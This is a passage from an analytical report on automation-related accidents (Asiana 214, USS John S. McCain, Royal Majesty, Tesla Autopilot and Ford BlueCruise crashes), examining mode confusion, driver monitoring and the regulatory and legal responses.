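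The pilots then switched off the crossbars of their flight directors, and the monitoring pilot switched his back on. According to the NTSB's *Operational Factors*, a set of slides from the investigation, the two were never off at the same moment. If they had been, the autothrottle would have returned to its speed mode and held 137 knots, which could have saved the aircraft. The 777's manuals did not mention that switching both off had this effect on the autothrottle.

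The target speed for landing was 137 knots. As the aircraft descended, its speed fell to the target and then kept falling:

| Height | Speed | Situation |
|---|---|---|
| 1,300 ft | 165 knots | The flying pilot selects 137 knots |
| 500 ft | 137 knots | Speed correct, engines still at idle |
| 219 ft | About 130 knots | Runway lights show the aircraft well below the correct path |
| About 90 ft | 110 to 114 knots | The monitoring pilot calls "speed" and adds power |
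| 39 ft | 103 knots | The stall warning shakes the controls |

The speed reading at 500 ft, the height where Asiana's pilots had to decide whether their approach was stable, was misleading because the speed was correct at that moment but dropping by roughly a knot every second. The engines were at 24 per cent of their reference speed, when a stable approach needed about 56 per cent. The aircraft was also descending too fast. Under the airline's rules, the crew should have abandoned the landing.

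At its rate of descent, the aircraft was six to eight seconds from the ground when the monitoring pilot pushed the thrust levers forward. Jet engines take several seconds to build up power from idle, and these had reached only about 50 per cent when the stall warning began. The crew called for a go-around about three seconds before impact.

The pilots had enough information to notice the problem earlier. The mode display highlighted the change to HOLD for 10 seconds, and the main displays showed the airspeed throughout. But the flying pilot had not called out the modes he selected, and the monitoring pilot was busy with the flaps when the flying pilot chose flight level change. *Lasting Impact* (Rosenkrans, 2015) reports that William Bramble, who worked on the NTSB investigation, said the monitoring pilot failed to detect the low speed for about 17 seconds and the flying pilot for at least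 24. Bramble's explanation was that people look where they expect something to need their attention. Pilots who thought a machine was controlling the speed had less reason to check it, especially when tired and busy with the descent.

The flying pilot also missed a physical cue. Pilots normally adjust a control called trim so they do not have to keep pulling on the control column. He had not done this, so he was already pulling with 15 to 20 lb of force at the correct speed. The small extra pull needed as the aircraft slowed was hard to notice.

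Sources differ on whether anyone had told the pilots about the gap in the safety feature. Informa Markets states that neither Asiana's training nor Boeing's manuals mentioned it. But *FLCH*, a post on a pilots' forum that quotes the NTSB's full report, reproduces a note that the autothrottle would not activate automatically in flight level change mode. Rosenkrans adds that a ground instructor recalled warning a class that included the accident pilot. Both accounts may be partly right. NTSB board member Robert Sumwalt said that a pilot could work out the answer by piecing the documents together but that "it wasn't clearly presented", according to AOPA, the US pilots' association.

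Three years earlier, the same logic had surprised a test pilot at the FAA, the US aviation regulator. He had 500 hours on the 777 and was flying a Boeing 787, whose autothrottle worked in much the same way. He selected flight level change, then interrupted the manoeuvre to avoid other traffic, which put the autothrottle into HOLD. As the speed fell, he waited for the autothrottle to wake up. It did not, so he added power himself. Stephen Boyd of the FAA later told the NTSB's hearing on Asiana 214 that the autothrottle did not wake up because it "was already awake".

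### USS John S. McCain: steering at the wrong station

Before the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* collided, a sailor was steering it by hand. The confusion arose when the crew moved control from one person to another, not when an autopilot reached its limits.

Before dawn on 21 August 2017, the USS *John S. McCain* was overtaking the tanker *Alnic MC* in the Singapore Strait when it turned left into the tanker's path. Ten sailors died and 48 were injured. The NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* attributes the turn to events after a "perceived loss of steering". The steering had not failed, and the US Navy's report, released in November 2017, explains why the crew thought it had.

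The bridge had a control console with two adjacent stations, the helm and the lee helm. At about 5:19 am, the commanding officer saw that the helmsman was struggling to steer and adjust the ship's speed at the same time. He ordered the crew to move the speed control to the lee helm and leave the steering at the helm. The crew accidentally moved the steering as well. The system was in a backup manual mode that allowed one station to take control of the steering without confirmation at the other.

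The helmsman was now turning a wheel that had no effect, so he reported a loss of steering. The transfer had also centred the rudder. He had been holding it between 1 and 4 degrees to the right to keep the ship straight, so the ship began to swing left.

The commanding officer responded by ordering the ship to slow down, which was sensible if the steering had really failed. The ship had two propellers, one on each side, and the crew could control them together or separately. At that moment the two controls were not linked, and the sailor at the lee helm slowed only the left propeller. The right one continued at its earlier setting for more than a minute. When two propellers push unequally, they turn a ship as well as driving it forward:

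*turning force = (right thrust − left thrust) × half the distance between the propellers*

More thrust on the right creates a turning moment that pushes the bow to the left, so the order to slow down made the turn worse.

About three minutes after the report of lost steering, the crew regained control from a station at the stern and matched the two propellers, but it was too late to avoid the collision. Singapore's Ministry of Transport also attributed the turn to a series of missteps after the propulsion controls were transferred, and found that the ships collided within three minutes of the destroyer starting to turn. The tanker's crew had assumed that the destroyer would pass safely ahead.

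The destroyer's bridge team numbered 14, including the commanding officer, according to a safety summary by the Naval Safety Command. But the Navy found that several of them lacked a basic understanding of how to transfer steering and thrust between stations. Some had come temporarily from another ship with a different steering system, and their training had not covered the differences adequately. Fatigue made things worse. The Washington Examiner's *'30 seconds'* reports that several were severely fatigued and that the crew could still have avoided the collision about half a minute before it happened.

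### Design, training or seamanship

The accidents unfolded at very different speeds, but their mechanisms were similar:

| | *Royal Majesty* | Asiana 214 | USS *John S. McCain* |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who or what changed the mode** | The GPS receiver, after a cable came loose | The autothrottle, after the pilot moved the thrust levers | The crew, by accident, while moving the speed control |
| **What the crew believed** | The position came from satellites | The autothrottle was controlling speed | The steering had failed |
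| **What could have alerted them** | Small letters on a screen in the chart room | The word HOLD, highlighted for 10 seconds | A wheel that had no effect |
| **Training on the mode** | Informal, with little practice in malfunctions | Incomplete, with unclear manuals | Inadequate on transfers between stations |
| **Time from the change to impact** | 33.5 hours | Little more than a minute | Three to four minutes |

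The case for blaming the crew is strongest for the *Royal Majesty*. Its second officer had nearly two hours of evidence that the ship was in the wrong place, and he gave the master false information about a buoy. Ordinary seamanship, such as looking at a longer-range radar picture, could have saved the ship and did not require understanding the GPS receiver. But his failures do not explain why the first day's navigation went wrong, since the ship spent most of that time in open ocean with no landmarks to check the display against.

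The NTSB found that the probable cause of the grounding was the officers' overreliance on the automation, the cruise line's failure to train them, the design of the bridge system and the second officer's inaction. The officers had learned on the job, mostly by watching colleagues use equipment that was working normally. The cruise line had not bought the manufacturer's classroom and simulator courses, and no international rule required it to.

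The NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (2014) identifies four failures by the pilots as the probable cause of the Asiana 214 crash, including poor monitoring of the airspeed and a late decision to abandon the landing. It lists the complexity of the automation and its inadequate description in manuals and training only as contributing factors. The airline acknowledged its pilots' responsibility but also blamed the autothrottle and the warnings, according to AIN's *Asiana Critical of Boeing 777’s Autothrottle Design* (2014).

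This ordering seems too hard on the pilots for the mode error, though not for the approach as a whole. They could read their airspeed whatever they believed about the autothrottle, and they should have abandoned an unstable approach at 500 ft. But other Asiana pilots and an FAA test pilot shared the flying pilot's misunderstanding, so the fault for it is unlikely to be his alone. In a 2012 study that Bramble cited, 60 per cent of pilots said they did not feel fully comfortable with their understanding of the automation until they had flown with it for about three months.

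An earlier crash near Amsterdam supports the case against the design. In February 2009 the autothrottle of a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737 stopped maintaining the airspeed during an approach, and the crew noticed too late. Dekker, who wrote a human-factors report on the accident, found that a corrupted input could make one part of the automation behave as though the aircraft were landing while another part went on flying. He also criticised training across the industry for not teaching pilots how subtle faults affected the system. Unlike in the Asiana crash, the automation was responding to a faulty input, but in both cases the pilots trusted an autothrottle that had stopped protecting their speed.

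The causes of the *John S. McCain* collision had less to do with the person at the controls. The NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019) names the main causes in its title. The NTSB also counted the backup manual mode as a contributing factor, because it permitted an unintended transfer of steering control. The helmsman's report was reasonable, given that the wheel had no effect. The bridge team failed to check which station had control, and better training or a clear procedure would have made that check routine.

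A single change to the design, the training or the crew's behaviour might have prevented each accident, so the explanations do not exclude one another. The remedies differ in how much they depend on people at the moment of failure. A crew trained to recognise HOLD must still notice it while busy. An autothrottle that adds power at low speed in every mode would not depend on the crew noticing, although it would have to avoid adding power when pilots did not want it. The case for changing the design is therefore the strongest, but design cannot be the only remedy, because designers overlook things too. The *Royal Majesty*'s position alarm was meant to guard against bad GPS data, but it was useless because nobody had considered what would happen if both of its inputs came from dead reckoning.

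### What changed afterwards

After the *Royal Majesty* grounding, STN Atlas updated how its navigation systems read data from other equipment and took steps to prevent receivers capable of dead reckoning from being connected to them. The NTSB wanted future systems to compare positions from independent receivers and to sound alarms that continue until someone silences them. It also recommended failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers list the ways each component could fail and trace the consequences. The NTSB concluded that this analysis would probably have revealed the weaknesses of the ship's system, but that it had to cover the final installation because the equipment varied from ship to ship.

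Boeing had already added clearer guidance to the 787's manual in response to the FAA test pilot's surprise and similar concerns at EASA, but the NTSB (2014) found the 777's documentation inadequate. It recommended to the FAA better training on the 777's autothrottle and a demonstration of when the autothrottle does not protect against low speed. It also called for a low-speed alert suited to landing, since the existing one was meant for cruising flight and came too late. Asiana added straight-in visual approaches to its training.

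The problem extended beyond one airline. ACT ARC, an advisory committee to the FAA, examined incident reports, flight data and observations of ordinary flights, and found that pilots lacked understanding and awareness of the modes on their displays. ACT ARC (2017) recommended that airlines publish procedures for responding when the automation enters a state the crew did not intend. Such a procedure helps only after someone notices that something is wrong, so it would have done little for the Asiana crew before the final seconds.

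Designers can also look for mode confusion before a system enters service. In *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, Rushby proposes describing both the machine and the operator's understanding of it as sets of states, with rules for moving between them. A program called a model checker then searches for sequences of events that make the two descriptions conflict. For the 777, the description of the pilot's understanding might include the rule that the autothrottle controls the speed whenever it is switched on. The search could then find that selecting flight level change and then moving the thrust levers leaves the autothrottle on but not controlling the speed. The method depends on describing the operator's beliefs correctly, and a designer who does not suspect a misunderstanding may leave it out.

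The US Navy changed the equipment as well as the training. In August 2019 it said it would replace the touchscreen throttles on its destroyers with physical ones, after a survey found that crews preferred them. Physical levers show at a glance whether the two engine settings match, and the *John S. McCain*'s crew had failed to notice that theirs did not. Crews still need a clear display of which station controls the rudder, which the levers do not show, and a procedure for confirming every transfer of control.

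## Tesla Autopilot on roads it was not designed for

Autopilot is Tesla's name for driver-assistance features that steer a car and control its speed. It is a Level 2 system, so the driver must watch the road throughout. Tesla intended the steering feature for roads without crossing traffic, but the software let drivers use it on almost any road with clear lane markings. Two drivers using it died when trucks crossed in front of their cars. Neither car issued a takeover request for the truck, so each driver had to notice it without help.

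### How Autopilot worked

The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), a report on a fatal crash near Williston, Florida, describes the early Autopilot system. Its adaptive cruise control held the speed the driver had set, slowed for slower vehicles ahead and accelerated again when the lane cleared. Autosteer, which kept the car in its lane, could be switched on once cruise control was active and the system had found lane markings.

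The car also had a collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which were designed to detect slow, stopped or braking vehicles ahead in the same lane, not traffic crossing from the side. This limitation was normal at the time. The US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), asked a dozen manufacturers about their emergency braking, and none said theirs was designed to brake for crossing vehicles.

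Autopilot monitored the driver by measuring torque, or turning force, on the steering wheel. The weight of the driver's hands was enough to register. The system had no direct way to detect whether the driver was watching the road. If it sensed no torque for long enough, it displayed the message "Hold Steering Wheel", then sounded a chime, then a louder one. If the driver ignored these and a final message, the car slowed to a stop in its lane with its hazard lights flashing. A driver could reset the sequence any number of times by touching the wheel.

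Above 45 mph, the first message appeared after one to five minutes without hands on the wheel. At lower speeds, it appeared only if the car took a sharp enough bend.

These alerts meant only that Autopilot had detected no hands on the wheel, so they were not takeover requests. They could sound on an empty, straight road and not sound when a truck pulled out.

Tesla told drivers in the owner's manual to use Autosteer only on "highways and limited-access roads" and to pay full attention. Limited-access roads have ramps for entry and exit, and no cross traffic. Tesla used the car's map data on road types to restrict Autopilot's speed. The limit was 5 mph above the posted speed limit on two-lane roads without a central divider, and 90 mph on roads that Tesla classed as "preferred". Tesla did not use the same data to keep Autopilot from operating on unsuitable roads.

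### Williston and Delray Beach

On the afternoon of 7 May 2016, a man was driving a Model S east near Williston on US-27A, a divided four-lane highway with side roads and private driveways. A truck coming the other way turned left across his lanes. The car hit the side of the trailer at 74 mph, 9 mph above the speed limit, and passed underneath it. The impact sheared off the roof and killed him.

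Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip. In that time, the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel seven times, for a total of 25 seconds, or about 1 per cent of the time. The longest interval without hands on the wheel was nearly six minutes. The car displayed its first message seven times and escalated to the first chime six times, but never to the second. The driver responded to the alerts, but only by briefly touching the wheel.

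The driver's last input came 1 minute 51 seconds before the crash, when he raised the cruise speed to 74 mph. Neither he nor the car braked or steered to avoid the truck, and the car's records gave no sign that the system had detected it.

The weather was clear and the road was straight. The NTSB calculated that the two drivers could have seen each other for up to 10.4 seconds, at a distance of 345 metres. By the earlier calculation, a driver with an average takeover time needs about half that distance, 168 metres, to stop from this speed. The Tesla's driver had somewhat less time than this comparison suggests, because the truck became a threat only when it began to turn. But the NTSB concluded that either driver had enough time to prevent the crash. It could not determine why the Tesla's driver was inattentive.

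A very similar crash happened in Delray Beach, Florida, on 1 March 2019. The NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* describes a truck that slowed for a stop sign at the end of a farm's access road but did not stop. It was crossing US Highway 441 at about 11 mph when a Model 3 hit the trailer at 69 mph and passed underneath, killing the car's driver. He had not braked or tried to steer around the truck. A five-mile stretch of the highway there had about 34 intersections and private driveways, according to Engadget's *NTSB criticizes Tesla Autopilot design in Model 3 crash report* (2020). Tesla's analysis found that Autopilot had not treated the truck as a threat.

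Overdrive's *Tesla sedan's Autopilot system was active at time of fatal crash* reports that the Delray Beach driver switched on Autopilot only about 10 seconds before the impact, and that the car sensed no hands on the wheel for just under the last 8 seconds. Faster hands-off alerts would probably not have saved him. Even a European rule that the NTSB had discussed after Williston, which required a first warning after 15 seconds, would have been too slow. If Autopilot had been unavailable on that highway, he would have been steering and controlling the speed himself, although he might still have failed to see the truck.

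The NTSB attributed each crash to a truck driver who failed to give way and a car driver who relied too much on the automation. It also cited the design of Autopilot, which let drivers disengage from driving. In the Delray Beach case, it also cited as contributing factors Tesla's failure to limit the system to the conditions it was designed for and NHTSA's failure to develop a way to check that manufacturers set such limits.

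### Failures on suitable roads

Autopilot also failed on the kind of road it was meant for. In March 2018, it steered a Model X out of its lane on a limited-access highway in Mountain View, California, and into the area between the main road and an exit. The car hit an impact-absorbing barrier, and the driver died. He had taken no evasive action, and the car had not detected his hands on the wheel. The NTSB considered this consistent with distraction by a phone, according to ISHN's *Tesla crash investigation yields 9 NTSB safety recommendations*.

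Earlier that year, a Tesla on Autopilot was following another vehicle on a motorway in Culver City, California. When that vehicle moved out of the way of a stationary fire engine, the Tesla accelerated into the fire engine. The driver reported no injuries and described eating a bagel and drinking coffee before the crash, according to ETSC's *New concerns about over-reliance on driver assistance systems*.

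All four cases were undetected exits, but the Florida ones would have been much easier to detect. US-27A and US 441 had crossing traffic every day, and a map could have shown that they were outside Autopilot's intended domain before either driver switched it on. In the California crashes, a map would have shown that the road was suitable, so preventing them required better sensing and steering, or a driver who was watching.

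### The NTSB's recommendations

After the Williston crash, the NTSB made two recommendations to six manufacturers with Level 2 systems: Volkswagen, BMW, Nissan, Mercedes-Benz, Tesla and Volvo. It asked them to add safeguards that would limit these systems to the conditions they were designed for (H-17-41), and to develop better ways to sense whether a driver was engaged and to alert one who was not (H-17-42).

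The NTSB made its second recommendation because steering torque is a weak measure of attention. Driving is mainly a visual task, and a driver can hold the wheel while looking elsewhere. The NTSB noted that some manufacturers were already turning to cameras, such as the one in the 2018 Cadillac CT6 that tracked the driver's head position. Cameras also have weaknesses, as later crashes of Ford cars showed.

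Tesla had already changed its alerts in September 2016. Above 45 mph on preferred roads, the first message now came after three minutes if the car was following another vehicle and after two minutes if it was not. After three warnings, Autosteer switched off for an hour or until the driver restarted the car. But drivers could still use Autopilot on any road with adequate lane markings.

Volkswagen, Nissan and BMW told the NTSB how their systems kept drivers engaged, and the agency accepted their answers, according to Claims Journal (2020). Tesla sent no formal reply. In October 2021 the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, wrote to Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, inviting him to "complete action on the safety recommendations we issued to you four years ago". Insurance Journal (2021) reported that Tesla had still not officially responded. The NTSB cannot compel a manufacturer to respond.

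The status of the first recommendation is unclear. The NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* page lists it in the same entry as H-17-43, which asked two trade associations to tell their members about the issue. According to the entry, "this recommendation" was closed on 15 September 2024. The singular suggests that only H-17-43 was closed, and the page shows no closure for the recommendation on driver monitoring.

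### Who decides where Autopilot can be used

In a later lawsuit, Tesla argued that in a Level 2 system, unlike a Level 3 one, the driver determines when it is appropriate to engage the automation (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions*, 2025). This is consistent with the driver's role in SAE Level 2. On this view, a driver who uses Autopilot on an unsuitable road is misusing it, much like someone who sets ordinary cruise control on an icy road.

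The argument holds only if drivers know where the system is suitable, but Tesla had made this hard to judge. In its manual, Tesla approved the system for "highways", and US-27A is a highway in the ordinary sense. Tesla's software also classed it as a preferred road and would have allowed 90 mph there. A driver could reasonably, though wrongly, have taken this as approval. The NTSB concluded that the Williston driver either did not know of the manual's guidance or did not follow it.

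NHTSA also emphasised the driver's responsibility. The NTSB had asked it to develop a way to verify that manufacturers limited their systems to suitable conditions (H-17-38). NHTSA (2018) first replied that it had no plans to do so and preferred to rely on its power to act against safety defects. In a longer reply, NHTSA (2020) called the goal "complex, resource-intensive, potentially impractical". The conditions include weather, lighting, traffic and speed as well as road type, and manufacturers can change their systems through software updates. US law also requires safety standards to be objective and practicable. NHTSA doubted that any single test could cover all the systems and conditions, and said that Level 2 systems relied on an attentive driver to manage the conditions.

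This is a good argument against trying to verify every condition at once, but a much weaker one against checking road type, which Tesla's cars could already look up on a map. NHTSA objected that a system limited to mapped roads would be hard to test on a closed track, but a manufacturer could presumably supply a test version that treated the track as a suitable road. A rule covering only road type would not have addressed fog, but it would have applied to both fatal Florida crashes.

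### NHTSA's investigation and the 2023 recall

In its 2020 letter, NHTSA also said that a defect investigation of Autopilot was not warranted at that time, but it opened one the following year. When it closed the investigation in 2024, NHTSA found that Tesla's "weak driver engagement system" was a poor match for how much Autopilot allowed drivers to do. This had produced a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do.

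NHTSA's analysis of the crashes found cases in which drivers took no evasive action, or acted late, across all versions of Tesla's hardware. It also criticised the name "Autopilot" for suggesting that the driver was not in control. NHTSA described driver disengagement as "foreseeable" and the resulting crashes as avoidable, which matters because a manufacturer has less excuse for misuse that it could have predicted. A collection of crashes can show that the same failure kept recurring, though not how Autopilot's crash rate compares with that of ordinary driving.

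On 12 December 2023, Tesla filed a recall covering all its models with any version of Autopilot and acknowledged that the system's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. Tesla intended the remedy to make warnings more effective and reduce mode confusion. It did not use geofencing, which restricts a feature to mapped areas or roads, to confine Autopilot to the roads it was designed for. The recall addressed the NTSB's concern about monitoring but not its concern about where drivers could use the system.

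NHTSA then opened an inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate. It told Tesla that 20 crashes had occurred since the recall, 14 of which involved front-end collisions or drivers who had inadvertently disengaged the system. The crashes show that the problem had not disappeared, but we cannot tell whether the remedy had reduced the crash rate without knowing how far people had driven with the new software.

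### The Benavides case

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot engaged on Card Sound Road, an undivided two-lane rural road in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly injured.

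Autopilot's cruise control was limited to 45 mph on this kind of road. McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the limit and took the car to 62 mph while Autopilot continued to steer. About 66 seconds before the crash, a message warned him that cruise control would not brake while he pressed the accelerator.

Unlike the car at Williston, this one detected what was ahead. It registered the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the parked Tahoe, but it did not warn McGee about any of them or apply its emergency brakes. Autopilot disengaged with a visual alert 1.65 seconds before the impact, without indicating why. McGee accepted that he would have had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet, about 11 seconds at his speed, if he had been looking.

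In three months of ownership, McGee had also accumulated 23 "strikeouts", in which Autopilot locked him out for ignoring its alerts to pay attention. He often got around them by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and switching Autopilot on again. On the day of the crash, he had already earned one strikeout and was one chime away from another. Tesla's systems recorded this behaviour, but the company did not significantly restrict his use of Autopilot.

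The plaintiffs argued that the car was defective because it lacked geofencing, a camera to monitor the driver, and automatic braking for hazards outside its lane. In August 2025 a jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible. It awarded $19.5 million to Benavides Leon's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Insurance Journal (2026) reported that Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, writing that the trial evidence "more than supports" it.

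Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), supporting Tesla, argues that no car available in 2019 would have prevented the crash. It says that the missing features were not standard in the industry, and that braking for hazards outside the lane could cause cars to brake for no reason. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the court to throw out the judgment. If it will not, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, they want the punitive damages cut to three times the compensatory damages, which would be about $128 million. The appeal was pending when the Chamber filed its brief in July 2026.

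The claim about industry practice is weaker than it sounds. By the time McGee bought his car, Cadillac was already using a camera to monitor drivers, and more than a year had passed since the NTSB recommended better driver monitoring and limits on where the systems could operate.

Causation is harder for the plaintiffs to prove. Their experts accepted that geofencing would not have stopped McGee from accelerating, and that he might have been distracted by his phone in a car without Autopilot. Other drivers had run the same stop sign without Autopilot. McGee testified that he thought the car would stop for a parked vehicle, which suggests that Autopilot made him more willing to look away, but nobody can know what he would have done without it.

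The record of strikeouts is stronger evidence against Tesla. It shows that the car had repeatedly flagged McGee as inattentive and that he could regain access to Autopilot within moments. Mary Cummings, one of the plaintiffs' experts, thought the 2023 recall remedy would "probably" have prevented the crash, because it would have suspended him from using Autopilot that day.

### Full Self-Driving

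Tesla's more advanced driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), is designed for city streets as well as highways. Tesla also uses a camera inside the car to monitor the driver's attention. A system designed for more types of road is less likely to be used on an unsuitable one, but a change in weather or visibility during a journey can still take it outside the conditions it was designed for.

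Four crashes, one of them fatal, prompted NHTSA to open an investigation in 2024 into how Full Self-Driving performs when sun glare, fog or airborne dust reduces visibility. Tesla relied on the drivers to choose the operational design domain, and NHTSA noted that they might not have known they were responsible for this.

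## The Ford BlueCruise crashes and driver monitoring

Ford's BlueCruise, a Level 2 system, has both safeguards the NTSB called for after the Williston crash. It allows hands-free driving only on approved highways, and a camera tracks where the driver is looking. Even so, two Mustang Mach-Es in hands-free mode hit stationary vehicles eight days apart in early 2024, one in San Antonio, Texas, and one in Philadelphia. The crashes killed three people. In both cars, the monitoring system rated the driver as attentive throughout the last five seconds before impact.

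### How the camera judges attention

Drivers can switch on the hands-free mode only on roads Ford has approved, which are limited-access highways that have detailed maps and meet requirements for lane width and curvature. A second mode, which requires hands on the wheel, works on most roads with clear lane markings at speeds up to 113 mph.

The camera sits on top of the steering column and faces the driver. Software uses the driver's head and eyes to estimate where the driver is looking, then assigns the gaze to a zone such as the windscreen, the instruments, the central touchscreen or the footwell. Only looking at the windscreen counts as attentive. After the driver has looked elsewhere for 5 continuous seconds, the car displays a warning and usually sounds a chime. If the driver is looking at the instruments, the chime follows 3 seconds after the visual warning. If the driver still does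 not look up, the car gives a continuous sound and an alert that can be felt, then brakes either to about 6 mph or to a stop.

Even gaze is only an indirect sign of attention. Ford did not design the camera system to detect drowsiness or intoxication. A separate feature monitors steering for signs of drowsiness, so it works only when the driver is steering manually.

### San Antonio: a timer that restarted too easily

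The San Antonio driver was following directions to a charging station on the central screen. The car chimed at him for looking away 29 seconds before the crash and again at 8 seconds. The monitoring system stored a detailed record of his gaze for only the last 5 seconds, which the NTSB recovered:

| Seconds before impact | Where he looked | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0 to 3.6 | Central screen | 1.4 seconds |
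| 3.6 to 3.2 | Road | 0.4 seconds |
| 3.2 to 1.6 | Central screen | 1.6 seconds |
| 1.6 to 1.2 | Road | 0.4 seconds |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | Central screen | 1.0 second |
| 0.2 to 0 | Road | 0.2 seconds |

The driver looked at the road for 1 second in total. The system recorded his gaze five times a second, and a single 0.2-second reading on the windscreen was normally enough to restart the 5-second timer. The timer therefore started again with each look at the screen and never came close to its limit. Under this rule, a driver could alternate indefinitely between looking away for 4.9 seconds and glancing up for 0.2 seconds, spending 96 per cent of the time looking away without hearing a chime.

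People can easily miss a rare hazard in such short glances. In laboratory studies that the NTSB cites, people could recognise a hazard from less than half a second of video when half of the scenes contained one. When only 1 per cent of scenes did, they missed 57 per cent of the hazards after brief viewing. A quiet highway at night is much closer to the second case. The driver also had to recognise that the Honda was stationary, mainly from how quickly it grew in his view.

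He would have had enough time to do so if he had been watching. The road was straight and lit, with a clear view for 1,300 feet, or about 12 seconds at his speed, and a driver ahead of him had already steered around the Honda. Even the second chime came early enough, 8 seconds before the crash. The average driver in the earlier calculation needed 168 metres to stop, which the car covered in about 5 seconds. But the chime was only a reminder to look up and did not warn him that a car was in the way. Within 3 seconds he was looking at the screen again.

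### Philadelphia: a phone in line with the road

At 3:16 am on 3 March, a Toyota Prius was disabled in the left lane of Interstate 95, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Mach-E hit the Elantra at 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone, killing the drivers of both stationary cars. The NTSB estimated the Ford driver's blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, roughly twice Pennsylvania's legal limit of 0.08. She had also used cannabis, though investigators could not establish when.

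The car had alerted her with a chime 26 seconds before the crash. For the last 5 seconds, it recorded her as looking at the windscreen and rated her attentive with high confidence. However, a photograph the camera took 2 seconds before impact shows her holding a dark object, probably a phone, at the top of the steering wheel.

Investigators recreated her position in a parked Mach-E and asked another driver to hold a phone above the wheel and look at it. Whether he held it upright or sideways, the system classed his gaze as "Front Windshield". When he looked at the top of the wheel without the phone, the system correctly classed his gaze as directed at the instruments. The raised phone was almost in line with the road, and the camera pointed at his face and could not capture what was between the wheel and the windscreen.

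The test showed that she could have used a phone in this way without an alert, but not that she did. Investigators could not examine her phone, and its records showed no call or text at the time of the crash. Alcohol might also explain why she did not react. The camera would not have helped in that case either, because the monitoring system classifies a drunk driver who faces the road as attentive.

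Her speed reduced the time she had to react. The bend limited her view to about 160 metres, or 5 seconds at 71 mph, and a car ahead may have blocked part of that view before it swerved around the Elantra. A driver with an average takeover time would have needed almost all of the 160 metres to stop. At 45 mph, the same driver would have had nearly 8 seconds and needed about half the distance.

Ford had a version of cruise control that followed posted speed limits, but BlueCruise did not require it, and drivers could set that version to exceed the limit by up to 20 mph. A lower speed limit in a work zone did not switch off the hands-free mode either.

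### Why the automatic brakes did not act

Adaptive cruise control would not slow for either obstacle, because it does not respond to stationary vehicles above 65 mph and both cars were going faster than that. (NHTSA's *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025) gives the threshold as 62 mph.) Automatic emergency braking, a separate system without that threshold, was switched on in both cars. It combines radar and camera data and brakes only when its confidence in a hazard reaches 5 on a scale from 0 to 5.

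In the Philadelphia crash, the sensors were tracking a moving vehicle 2 seconds before impact, probably the one that had just swerved. They detected the stationary Elantra only 0.4 seconds before impact, when it was 15 metres away, and with a confidence of 0. The camera had not identified a threat, so the NTSB thought the detection most likely came from radar alone. Manufacturers are reluctant to make cars brake hard for a stationary object that only radar has detected, because of the risk of false alarms.

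Less is known about the San Antonio crash, because the module that should have stored the sensor data recorded nothing about it. Other data showed that the system never requested emergency braking.

Ford told investigators it did not expect current radar and camera systems to brake for a stationary vehicle in conditions like these, at night and at highway speed. The Mach-E had done well in safety tests, but the American tests of automatic braking for a stopped car ran at no more than 25 mph, and the European ones at about 50 mph.

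The two safeguards therefore left a gap, because a map can show that a road is suitable but not that the sensors will recognise an obstacle in the lane. Both Fords were on approved highways and below the 80 mph limit for hands-free driving. Hands-free mode gave the driver the least to do, but at those speeds and at night, the driver was probably the only effective protection against a stationary car.

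A new US standard should improve automatic braking at high speeds. From September 2029, most new cars must avoid hitting a stationary vehicle at speeds up to 62 mph and must at least start braking at speeds up to about 90 mph. In an NTSB example, such braking would slow a car from 74 mph to 39 mph before impact, reducing the estimated risk of serious or fatal injury from about 76 per cent to less than 1 per cent.

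### The San Antonio drive under European rules

Euro NCAP, a European programme that rates the safety of new cars, has stricter requirements for driver monitoring. To earn a top rating, a car must issue an alert when the driver looks away from the road continuously for more than 3 seconds. It must also detect repeated shorter glances that add up to 10 seconds within any 30-second period. That count resets only when the driver looks at the road for 2 seconds.

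In the last 5 seconds before the San Antonio crash, the driver's recorded looks at the screen would not have broken either rule on their own. They totaled 4 seconds and none lasted 3, although the first may have begun before the recording did. But each of the two earlier chimes meant that the driver had been looking away for at least 5 seconds, so the 3-second rule would have triggered both alerts at least 2 seconds sooner. The second would have come at least 10 seconds before impact instead of 8.

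The result under the cumulative rule depends on whether he ever looked at the road for 2 full seconds:

| When he last looked at the road for 2 seconds | Time spent looking away since then | Cumulative alert |
|---|---|---|
| Before the gaze that set off the first chime | At least 10 seconds by the second chime | At least 8 seconds before impact |
| Between the two chimes | At least 9 seconds by impact | Possible, but perhaps too late |
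| After the second chime | At most 5 seconds by impact | None |

The data do not show which row is correct, because the car kept no continuous record of his gaze before the last 5 seconds. The NTSB estimated that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, but this counts the entire gaze that led to the first chime, most of which came before those 30 seconds. The records show that he looked away for at least about 10 of them. The calculation also cannot show whether he would have seen the Honda, because an earlier alert might have changed what he did next.

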